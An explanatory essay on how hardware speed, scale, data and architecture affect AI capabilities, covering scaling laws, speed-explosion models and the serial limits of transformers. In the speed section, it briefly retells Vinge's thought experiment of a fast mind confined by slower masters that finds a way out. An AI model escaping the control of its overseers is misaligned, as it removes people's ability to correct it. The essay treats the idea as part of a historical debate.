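# Hardware Speed, Scale and Architecture as Sources of Stable Abstraction, Persistent Identity and Long-Range Coherence in AI

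## The question and the basic concepts

Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks that acquired much of their ability by learning to predict text. Developers have improved them by using more computation, which in practice means bigger networks, more text and faster chips, and by changing how the networks are designed and how they learn. People who forecast AI disagree about which matters more. Their answer affects the dates they predict, because nobody can schedule new ideas about network design the way a company schedules chip orders.

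Suppose a laboratory gets chips that run a thousand times faster than its old ones. Its current model has some familiar failings. It solves a word problem about trains, then gets the same problem wrong when the trains are changed to ferries. In a long conversation, it gives careful advice at first but ends up agreeing with whatever the user has just typed. On a week-long programming job, it chooses one date format on Monday and by Wednesday is writing code that assumes another. Which of these failings would disappear with the new chips, and which would remain until someone builds a different kind of network?

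That depends first on what the laboratory does with the chips. It could repeat its last training run, which would take a little over two hours instead of three months and produce the same model with the same failings. It could spend the same three months doing a thousand times as much training. Or it could leave the model unchanged and have it do far more computation for each answer. People call all three "more compute", and part of the dispute comes from failing to distinguish them.

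### The parts of a model and what they cost

A neural network is a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The architecture is the fixed plan for which numbers combine with which, and in what order. A program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Training sets the parameters by nudging them so that the token that really came next would have received a higher probability. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, the model card for a system that anyone can download, reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and trillions of tokens of training text.

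A model's training text is its data, and the quality of that text matters as well as the amount. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using different combinations of yearly model recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. They found that improvements in the text had saved more computation than improvements in the recipes. Framing the question as "scale versus architecture" therefore leaves out data quality.

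Developers call this first stage pretraining. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as a helpful assistant, among other things.

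Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs per second, so a slow chip that runs for long enough delivers as much training compute as a fast one.

A rule of thumb gives the size of the bill. To process one token, the network uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so 2 operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice that, so 4 more. With N parameters and D training tokens, training compute C is therefore

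C ≈ 6 × N × D

Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying six by 70 billion by 1.4 trillion gives an estimate of about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for its training. The estimate leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) could safely ignore this computation because its models handled only 1,024 tokens at a time, but it makes up a larger share of the total with longer texts.

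Inference compute is the computation needed to run the finished model. Only the first 2 operations per parameter apply here, so Chinchilla needs around 140 billion operations for each token it reads or writes. The total grows with the length of the output, and many current models write a long chain of thought before they answer. A chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes and reads back while it works on a problem. Ten thousand tokens of it would take a model of Chinchilla's size about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ operations.

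The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can take into account, including the question, any documents, and its own output so far. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token unless other software puts it back. Doing so is one job of a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, notes, retries or other agents to work with. If a programming agent keeps a to-do file and reruns its tests after every change, that behavior may be largely due to the scaffold, which doesn't change the model's parameters.

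### Two ways to process a sequence

Most leading language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, called attention, calculates for every position how relevant each earlier position is, and mixes in information from those positions in proportion to their relevance. The second, a small network, transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to calculate the probability of each possible next token.

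When the text already exists, as it does in training, a transformer layer can process all positions at the same time. This suits modern chips, which are good at parallel computation (many operations at once) and gain much less on serial computation, where each step depends on the one before. The layers must still run in order, but their number is fixed. Chinchilla has 80, so every token gets 80 rounds of processing, whether the next word is "the" or the answer to a hard sum. To perform a longer series of dependent steps, a transformer has to generate intermediate tokens and use them as input, as it does in a chain of thought.

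A recurrent network works through the text one token at a time and carries along a running summary of fixed size, its hidden state. At each step it combines the old summary with the new token:

h(t) = f( h(t−1), x(t) )

Here x(t) is the token at step t, h(t) is the summary after that step, and f is the learned calculation applied at every step. Each step must wait for the previous one to finish, which makes training slow on parallel hardware. The advantages are that the series of dependent steps grows with the text, and that the summary takes up no more memory after a novel than after a sentence. However, everything the network will need later has to fit in the summary.

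A contract might define "the Purchaser" on page one and use the phrase again on page forty. A transformer with all forty pages in its context window can draw on the definition directly. A recurrent network must preserve the definition through thousands of updates to its running summary of the text. Kaplan and colleagues saw the effect of this difference when they compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a widely used recurrent design. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. The comparison covered only one recurrent design and short passages, so it doesn't settle what a newer design could do.

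### Scaling laws

The usual measure of progress in pretraining is the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A lower loss means better predictions. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

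A scaling law is a fitted formula for how the loss falls as parameters, data or training compute grow. The simplest kind is a power law:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

L is the loss, C₀ is a constant, and α, the scaling exponent, sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found an exponent of about 0.05 for training compute. At that rate, a thousand times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.71, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The loss fell slowly, but the trend was remarkably regular, which makes it useful for planning. They also found that the network's depth and width had little effect on the loss once its total size was fixed. Architecture can still matter, because depth and width are only a small part of it, and it did make a difference in the same paper's comparison with LSTMs.

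Kaplan and colleagues wrongly concluded that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times bigger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Large models of the next two years followed that pattern. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one token per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to look at the question again. They described the loss with a formula that separates size from data:

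L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the error that no model can remove, since text is not fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grow. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Chinchilla, the model trained to test this, used the same training compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

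Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error in the 2020 result to the training schedule. The 2020 team had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) puts more weight on two other choices. The 2020 team had worked with small models, and its parameter counts left out those that turn tokens into vectors, which are a large share of a small model. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed the 2022 paper's data from a published graph and showed that the software behind the third of its three estimates had stopped too early. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit gives about 20, in line with the other two estimates and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla.

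With the corrected formula, the thousandfold chips can be put to work, at least on paper. If the laboratory starts from Chinchilla's budget and spends a thousand times as much training compute, parameters and tokens should each grow about 32-fold, to 2.2 trillion parameters and 44 trillion tokens. The predicted loss falls from 1.97 to 1.86. That looks like very little until one remembers the floor, E, which sits at 1.82. Of the error that training could remove, about 70% is gone. (The largest models behind the fit had some 16 billion parameters, so this is a long extrapolation.)

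Developers no longer treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses, but companies also have to pay for inference. Developers therefore overtrain small models on purpose. By the same corrected formula, a model half the size of Chinchilla could match its loss with 3.6 trillion training tokens. Training it would take about 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but inference would take half as much per token.

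According to Weng's *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (2026), the core use of scaling laws is still deciding how to divide compute between model size and data. Researchers also use them to compare designs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues fitted separate curves to LSTMs and transformers to find the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed for the same performance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that the laws are empirical fits, useful only within controlled experimental conditions.

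### What an average leaves out

These formulas predict an average over a vast number of tokens, so they don't distinguish a wrong guess about a comma from a wrong guess about the date format. How much can we learn from that average about the failings in the laboratory's model?

Kaplan and colleagues found that as a model's loss fell on the kind of text it had trained on, its loss on books and Wikipedia fell in step, so the gains were not confined to one kind of text. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the whole industry use loss as a shared measure. He argued that most other techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, and he published the figures for OpenAI's own models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), from the evaluation group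 METR, calculated that the loss had been falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that loss barely differs between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On his reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that time came from training after pretraining and from the shift to models that reason before they answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The test text was small and came from OpenAI's own code, and the company changed how it cuts text into tokens between models, but these weaknesses would have to distort the figures a lot to explain away a gap that large.

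Averaging can also hide a single serious error. Suppose a model must copy a string of a thousand digits. It gets 999 right with complete confidence, but gives the correct final digit a probability of only one in a thousand. The copy is wrong, yet the average loss is about 0.007, which looks nearly perfect. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this for a broad class of transformers. If such a model copies some endless sequence with complete certainty, there are other sequences that it copies wrongly even as their average loss shrinks towards zero with length. They saw the same pattern in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with a row of zeros and a row of zeros ending in a one. A long programming job can likewise fail because of one bad line among thousands of good ones.

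The 2022 study offers a little evidence about a model's character. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 unprompted text samples from Chinchilla and compared them with samples from Gopher. Chinchilla predicts text clearly better, but the average toxicity scores were almost identical, at 0.087 for Chinchilla and 0.081 for Gopher. Better prediction left this trait almost unchanged, though toxicity in unprompted text is very different from the steady character of an assistant.

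So a scaling law does not directly predict whether the laboratory's failings will go away. Each needs a definition and tests of its own:

- **Abstraction stability** is applying the same concept or rule correctly when wording, context or surface detail changes.
- **Identity persistence** is keeping the same character, commitments and preferences across a conversation, across sessions or across choices.
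- **Long-range coherence** is keeping a long series of steps consistent with one another and with the goal.

These are working definitions. Researchers study all three properties, often under other names, but the three terms are not a standard set, and the properties don't necessarily improve together. For example, a model that keeps to the same date format all week may still get the ferries wrong.

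## What faster hardware changes by itself

Strictly speaking, a speed-up means that the same program gives the same outputs sooner. If the laboratory moves its current model to the thousandfold chips and does nothing else, a ferry problem that took the model ten seconds to get wrong will take it a hundredth of a second. The answer will still be wrong. (Most language models choose each token partly at random, so it is really the probabilities that stay the same.)

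It seems obvious that producing the same answers sooner cannot make a system smarter. People have still argued about it for decades, partly because few speed-ups change only the speed. When answers arrive a thousand times sooner, people soon find a use for the time saved.

### A dog's mind at high speed

In the best-known thought experiment, from *Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked up by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that the captive would eventually find a way out, and he called such fast thinking "weak superhumanity". He then asked of a dog's mind, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?", to illustrate why "strong superhumanity" would take more than greater speed.

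Vinge left the question open, though the answer he expected is clear. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI researcher Marcus Hutter makes a similar comparison without any speed-up. He points out that people are more intelligent than dogs but not faster.

Nick Bostrom made the same distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, a speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster, while a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Bostrom's example of the first is a simulated human brain on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes his claim that such a brain, running at ten thousand times normal speed, could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom also thought that either kind could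 eventually build the other. This is plausible for a fast human mind, which could take up AI research, but much less plausible for a fast dog mind.

In *Genius dogs*, a post to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) asked whether a human or canine brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. He proposed training twenty poodles to perform the basic operations of a Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program given enough time and tape, and then copying their brains onto an enormous computer. There the dogs would run up and down a virtual tape, following simple instructions. The majority would overrule any dog that got bored and made a mistake. The poodles could then run a "universal intelligence algorithm", or a simulation of a human genius, and together they would perform feats of genius.

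In *Re: Genius dogs*, the programmer Hal Finney (1997) objected that Bostrom had assumed a superintelligent program already exists, when getting one is the hard part. He added that the dogs would be running a superintelligence, not be one themselves. Yudkowsky (1997) also made this second point, arguing that a program's intelligence doesn't depend on whether a person, a dog or a computer carries out its steps. He compared what he saw as Bostrom's mistake to that of the philosopher John Searle. In Searle's Chinese Room, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it, a man produces convincing Chinese by following a program's rules, without understanding the language. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (1997) distinguished the ability to find good solutions from the ability to solve many problems in a given time. He wrote that speed increases only the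 latter, and that an uploaded dog would still be a dog however long it lived.

Bostrom (1997) conceded the next day that only the whole system would be superintelligent, but he still defended a weaker claim about hardware.

### Does speed ever count as intelligence?

The case against speed can be put as a short argument:

1. A pure speed-up leaves the mapping from inputs to outputs unchanged.
2. Intelligence belongs to that mapping: it depends on which answers a system gives, and not on when it gives them.
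3. Therefore a pure speed-up adds no intelligence.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) assumes something similar in *The Singularity*, that an increase in speed with no other relevant change does not count as an increase in intelligence. The first premise is true by definition, but the second is questionable. It is also unclear whether any speed-up that matters in practice changes only speed.

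Faster hardware can let a system meet deadlines it would otherwise miss. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett (1987) described two machines that run the same program, one a million times slower than the other. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can steer a body through the real world. Dennett concluded that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, although he meant speed relative to events. If everything important in the world happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

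If a defender of the argument replies that a late answer is a different output from a prompt one, then a speed-up does change the mapping, and the first premise is false. Either way, Dennett has shown that speed can supply a missing ability, though only of a limited sort. A driving program that takes ten seconds to notice a pedestrian is useless, and one that takes a tenth of a second may be excellent, but cutting that to a ten-thousandth of a second hardly improves it. Faster hardware also won't stop a program from mistaking pedestrians for lampposts.

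Search is a better example of what speed can improve. A chess program given three minutes per move examines as many positions as it can, so on faster hardware the same code examines more and often picks a different, better move. Hutter notes that many AI algorithms are of this "anytime" kind, giving better results the more computation they get. However, the computation needed for further gains rises steeply. A post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy center, shows computer chess ratings climbing in a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially, so each doubling of power went with roughly the same small gain. Algorithms also improved a great deal over those years, so hardware alone must have contributed even less. Chess also has fixed rules and a clear result. For messier problems, especially ones that involve learning, Hutter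 says that most algorithms level off below the best possible performance however long they run.

Bostrom's fallback argument assumed no limit on computing time. He proposed that if a person of normal intelligence who knew some programming had an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras and robot arms, someone could in less than a week teach that person to program a superintelligence. He thought that the necessary algorithm might fit on the back of an envelope, and that nobody had bothered to find it because it would be hopelessly inefficient. One way would be to simulate evolution from the early Earth onward. Finney (1997) recalled a similar idea from the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler.

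Hutter's AIXI is a precisely defined agent that would make the best possible decisions in any environment, given infinite computation. No real computer can run it, but it implies that the need for clever design almost disappears as hardware becomes unlimited, which supports people who put their faith in scale. A thousandfold speed-up, however, is very far from unlimited hardware. It would let a brute-force search that tries every program in order of length reach programs only about ten bits longer in the same time, because each additional bit doubles the number of programs.

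The hardest case for the argument is a system that learns. A real dog changes with experience, so after a thousand years it may respond differently than it did at the start. How much it would learn depends on what is sped up. If only the dog's mind runs a million times faster, a thousand years of its life take less than nine hours in the outside world, and little happens in that time for it to learn from. Hutter points out that, in general, an agent sped up relative to its surroundings has more time to think about each observation but gets fewer observations. If the surroundings speed up too, as they could in a simulation, the dog gets its full thousand years of experience and behaves exactly as a dog at normal speed would after the same thousand years.

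Speed does not change how much this learner can get out of unlimited experience. Finney doubted that an average person would ever arrive at general relativity, however long they worked at it, and suggested giving ordinary people hard puzzles with no time limit to see how far they got. Vinge suspected that even an immortal human mind would resemble a tape loop after a few thousand years if its capacity never grew.

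The argument survives, I think, only for a fixed program doing a task without a deadline. — that is a narrow range.

Chalmers came to see the boundary between speed and intelligence as blurry. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years. He argues that this being would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, even if a human physicist could follow each step of its thinking. He suggests separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms, which is usually possible, and treating the choice of which to call intelligence as a matter of definition.

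### The speed explosion

If fast machines could design faster machines, speed might feed on itself. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and traces it to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, modeled it with two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. In the first equation, the community grows as fast as that spending can buy machines. In the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at 0.1733 so that x would double every four years if the community stayed at its initial size.

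Because more researchers make computing cheaper, and cheaper computing buys more researchers, c reaches infinity in a finite time. This takes about 11 years if R is 0.1, which is enough spending to add a tenth of the human community in a year at the starting price. With a tenth of that spending, it takes about 21.5 years. Solomonoff did not believe c would actually become infinite. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have stopped being valid, and his equations assumed that computing costs would keep falling exponentially.

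Yudkowsky's version from 1996, which Chalmers quotes, is simpler. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work, and the workers are computer programs. The first doubling takes two years. The workers now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The infinite series adds up to four years.

When Yudkowsky put this to a mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that the doubling would keep pace with the researchers' subjective time. The second objection seriously weakens the argument. If each doubling also needs one year of building work that faster thinking cannot shorten, the intervals shrink towards a year but never below it, and the result is ordinary exponential growth instead of infinity. At present, a gigawatt-scale data center takes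 about two years to build, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Yudkowsky later marked his essay as obsolete.

Even a successful speed explosion need not make anything more intelligent. Hutter considers a simulated world whose inhabitants and surroundings speed up together. The inhabitants would notice nothing unless they could see the real world, which would seem to slow down. People outside would see activity too fast to follow. If the extra computation were used to add inhabitants, each would remain as limited as before, though their society might make inventions faster. In a world consisting only of tic-tac-toe, players could not improve on perfect play however much they sped up.

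Chalmers agrees that the speed and intelligence explosions are logically independent, but thinks they would work well together. If each generation of machines were twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last, both explosions would occur within four years, up to the limits of physics. But doubling the speed does not itself produce the 10% gain in intelligence, which would need another source.

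### Three ways to spend a thousandfold speed-up

Suppose, generously, that the laboratory's chips are a thousand times faster in every respect. If it runs the same model on them, the week-long programming job takes ten minutes, but the code still mixes two date formats. The speed is useful because the programmers can spot the mistake, correct their instructions and run the job again the same morning, though the improvement in the code comes from their corrections.

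Using the extra speed for training produces a different model. With an illustrative exponent of 0.05, a thousand times the training compute cuts the reducible error, the part of the loss that training can remove, by about 29%. The 70% cut from the corrected Chinchilla formula corresponds to an exponent of roughly 0.18. The 0.05 exponent came from a fit to the whole loss, including the part that training cannot remove, so it probably understates how fast the reducible error shrinks. Neither percentage can be read directly as a reduction in ferry mistakes.

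The Chinchilla formula also requires about 32 times as much text, and faster chips do not increase how much people write. Like Hutter's sped-up agent, the laboratory has plenty of time to compute but too little new information to work with. It can have models generate text or practice on tasks with checkable answers, but then it relies on a new source of training data as well as on speed.

The laboratory could instead leave the parameters alone and let the model reason for a thousand times as long, extending a chain of thought from ten thousand tokens to ten million. The answers can change because the same network now takes far more steps to reach them. With time to check its work, the model may notice that the same arithmetic applies to ferries and trains, but it may also use the extra tokens to build on its first mistake.

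Alternatively, the model could make a thousand separate attempts. If each has a 0.5% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99.3%. The laboratory then needs a way to recognize the right answer, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests. Taking the most common answer would not help, since the right one may appear only about five times in a thousand. Extra attempts also do not help if the model has no chance of solving the problem.

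Reasoning at length has clearly improved AI performance in general. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI introduced its first reasoning models in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason first. Developers also trained the reasoning models differently, so longer reasoning cannot account for the whole difference.

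### What kind of speed has been growing

AI chips improve at different rates on different measures. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimated that operations per second grew about 35% a year. Performance per dollar has lately grown faster. Epoch AI estimates that the performance bought by the average dollar spent on AI chips rose by an average of 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, after inflation. There was almost no progress until mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The per-dollar figures cover only the purchase price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), which tracks a similar measure, cautions that electricity and cooling add to the cost, and that better software often brings large speed-ups of its own.

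Training compute has grown much faster than either. Epoch AI attributes its fivefold annual growth to more chips working in parallel, longer training runs and better chips. If a chip improves by a factor of 1.35 a year, the other two must together contribute a factor of about 3.7. The difference is easiest to see in how long each quantity would take to grow a thousandfold at its recent rate:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Years to grow a thousandfold |
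|---|---|---|
| Operations per second of a chip (Rahman) | 1.35× | 23 |
| Chip performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 1.49× | 17 |
| Total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter (Epoch AI) | 2.5× | 7.5 |
| Training compute of leading language models (Epoch AI) | 5× | 4.3 |

Even within a chip, nearly all of the improvement has come from doing more operations at once. Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the peak performance of the company's P100 from 2016, at 5.5 times the price. Over the same period, clock rates, which set how quickly a circuit can take one step after another, rose by less than 50%.

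Memory speed can limit how quickly a model generates text. A model of Chinchilla's size, stored at two bytes per parameter, fills 140 billion bytes, and the machine running it has to read all of them to produce the next token. At 5 trillion bytes per second, this takes 0.028 seconds, which limits the model to about 36 tokens per second. If the machine performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the arithmetic takes only about 0.00014 seconds, so making it a thousand times faster would leave the generation speed almost unchanged.

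The operator can use the idle circuits by serving many users at once, because the machine can read each parameter once and apply it to every user's next token. With a hundred users, the total rises to about 3,600 tokens per second, while each user still gets about 36. Splitting the model across several chips, so that each reads only part of it, speeds up a single answer until the time the chips spend exchanging results cancels the gain. Epoch AI's performance figures are theoretical peaks and do not include these delays.

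At 36 tokens per second, a chain of thought of ten thousand tokens takes under five minutes and one of ten million takes more than three days. With a thousand such machines, the laboratory could run a thousand separate ten-thousand-token attempts in the same five minutes, but not a single ten-million-token chain, because each token can be generated only after the one before it.

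## Problems that must be solved step by step

How much it matters that machines cannot share out a single long chain of thought depends on how many problems need one.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2025) compares two kinds of Sudoku puzzle. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill in many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others, so the solver has to work through a long series of deductions. Many easy puzzles may take the same total work as one hard puzzle, but adding solvers speeds up only the easy ones. The paper proposes that many problems in reasoning, decision making and physical simulation resemble the hard puzzle, and that AI will therefore progress on them only by doing more serial computation. FLOP counts don't show this difference because they include every operation, whether or not it depended on the result of an earlier one.

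Sudoku is only an illustration, because an ordinary grid always has 81 squares and the theory of parallel computation is about how the work grows as problems get larger. The shell game fits the theory better. A ball is under one of five cups, the operator swaps two cups at a time, and the player has to say where the ball is after a thousand swaps. Most people would follow the ball, which means taking the swaps in order, because where each swap sends the ball depends on where it already is.

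Enough helpers working in parallel can do this faster. One helper takes the first two swaps, another takes the next two, and so on. Each works out how a pair of swaps rearranges all five cups, which does not require knowing where the ball is. The helpers then combine the resulting 500 rearrangements in pairs, and repeat until a single rearrangement describes all thousand swaps. This takes ten rounds, and a million swaps would take twenty. The shell game is therefore less serial than it looks, though it still seems to need more rounds as the number of swaps grows.

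Some problems seem to allow no such merging. In Rule 110, a row of cells changes step by step, and each cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbors. Eight simple rules cover every case, yet nobody knows a way to find the thousandth row that is much faster than computing the rows in order. Computing the output of a circuit with many layers of logic gates is similar. Both problems are P-complete, which means that a fast parallel method for either would give one for every problem in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Few theorists expect to find such a method, but nobody had proved it impossible when Liu and colleagues wrote, and their hypothesis assumes that none exists.

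### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Theorists describe the limits of transformers using circuits, which are networks of simple gates that pass yes-or-no signals forward. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Each gate can compute "and", "or", "not" or a majority vote over any number of signals. Even with these limits, such circuits can multiply and sort numbers.

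A second class, NC1, allows the number of layers to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but each gate may combine only two signals. The five-cup game is in NC1, because the helpers' method works there. In the 1980s, David Barrington proved something much less obvious, which implies that the game is as hard as any problem in NC1. (The number of cups matters. With three or four, a method with a fixed number of layers exists.)

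The case against transformers as trackers of a changing state then has four steps:

1. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass, even if its width grows as a fixed power of the input's length.
2. The five-cup game is as hard as any problem in NC1.
3. TC0 and NC1 are different classes.
4. Therefore no such transformer can play the five-cup game correctly at every length in a single pass.

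The first two steps are proved. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the proof of the first. The proof replaces each part of each transformer layer with a small circuit. The circuits need majority gates because attention averages over many positions. Since the number of transformer layers is fixed, the whole stack of circuits has a fixed depth. The proof assumes that the network stores its numbers with limited precision, as real networks do.

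The third step is a conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August 2026 that no one had ruled out that TC0 equals P, a class that seems much larger. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, a paper from June 2026, describes proving that some explicit problem lies outside TC0 as a central open problem. Most theorists believe that the classes differ, but such beliefs now deserve a little less trust. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about which problems are hard. Within a day of each other, the two companies had also proved VP ≠ VNP, a hardness conjecture from the 1970s that most experts believed. The TC0 question could be settled just as suddenly, in either direction.

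In 2024, Chen, Peng and Wu proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that a transformer cannot apply as many functions one after another as it has layers if the prompt is long enough. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated the required length for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small Chinese model with 28 layers. That length has more than 10³⁴ digits, so the theorem has no direct bearing on any real prompt.

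### More layers, wider layers and loops

If a fixed number of layers is the obstacle, how fast does the number have to grow? Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that the logarithm is enough for any process that moves among a fixed number of states, including the shell game. Their construction handles n steps with

4 × ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. In effect, the layers do the helpers' merging. By this formula, a model with 32 layers could follow 64 swaps, and one with Chinchilla's 80 layers could follow about 262,000. (Merrill and Sabharwal give 107 and 440,000, which leaves out the rounding.)

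Training may not find a suitable set of weights even if one exists, so they also trained transformers on a version of the game. Each model was trained on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects and had to give the combined result after each rearrangement. They recorded the furthest position at which a model was still at least 95% accurate. That distance doubled with about every five extra layers. On their fitted line, 6 layers reach about 23 steps and 24 layers about 310.

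Width helped far less than depth. Doubling the width of a 6-layer network added only about seven steps. If that trend continued, a 6-layer network would have to be some 700 trillion numbers wide to match the 24-layer one, while the widest network trained was 1,024 numbers wide. Depth had little effect on loss in the 2020 scaling-law study, so a developer who looked only at loss might never notice the advantage of depth. Liu and colleagues describe a similar result from robot control, where a network with 8 layers of width 256 controlled a simulated humanoid better than one with 4 layers of width 4,096.

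Extra layers run one after another, so they slow down every token, including the easy ones. A looped transformer reduces some of that waste by passing its vectors through the same block of layers repeatedly. This needs no extra parameters, and the number of loops can grow with the length of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal's main proof uses a looped design with a block of eight layers that repeats log₂ n times, so a thousand steps take ten loops. Nine more layers follow the last loop. Each loop takes as long as the same number of ordinary layers, but all positions in the text go through it together, so training remains parallel.

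Looping a logarithmic number of times is not enough for Rule 110 or the circuit of logic gates, unless every problem in P has a fast parallel solution. Their updates do not seem to combine into a compact form, so the network has to carry them out in order. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) explains that a transformer updates its record of a situation by combining the old record with new input, and that the result appears in a higher layer than the old record did. Each further update moves the record up again, until no layers remain. Looping allows more updates but does not remove the limit.

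The effect can appear in ordinary conversation. Mozer and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, about a man named Fred who takes his fishing pole and drives to the bank. The model recommended footwear for a river bank, but when asked whether Fred would find an ATM there, it said this was highly likely. Earlier research on a smaller Google model, Gemma 2 9B, suggests why. That model identified the right meaning of "bank" only in its deeper layers, so the lower layers processing later words could not use it. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

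Repeating a computation does not always add serial depth. Diffusion models produce images by removing noise in many small steps, one after another, but Liu and colleagues proved that if the network inside such a model is limited to TC0, the whole model is too, even with infinitely many steps. The proof requires a well-trained network and an output whose complexity does not grow with the problem.

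### True recurrence and its linear relatives

A recurrent network has no fixed limit on the number of dependent steps it can perform, because it performs more of them as the text gets longer. For the shell game, it only has to store which cup hides the ball and update that after each swap. For bigger problems, its fixed-size summary may be too small to hold all the information it needs, even when it has enough steps.

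*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (Keiblinger, 2025) tested models on short computer programs full of forward jumps. Whether an instruction runs depends on what the previous ones did, so there is no way to know in advance which lines matter. A single-layer LSTM handled considerably longer chains of dependent instructions than transformers did. It also beat Mamba, a newer design often described as recurrent.

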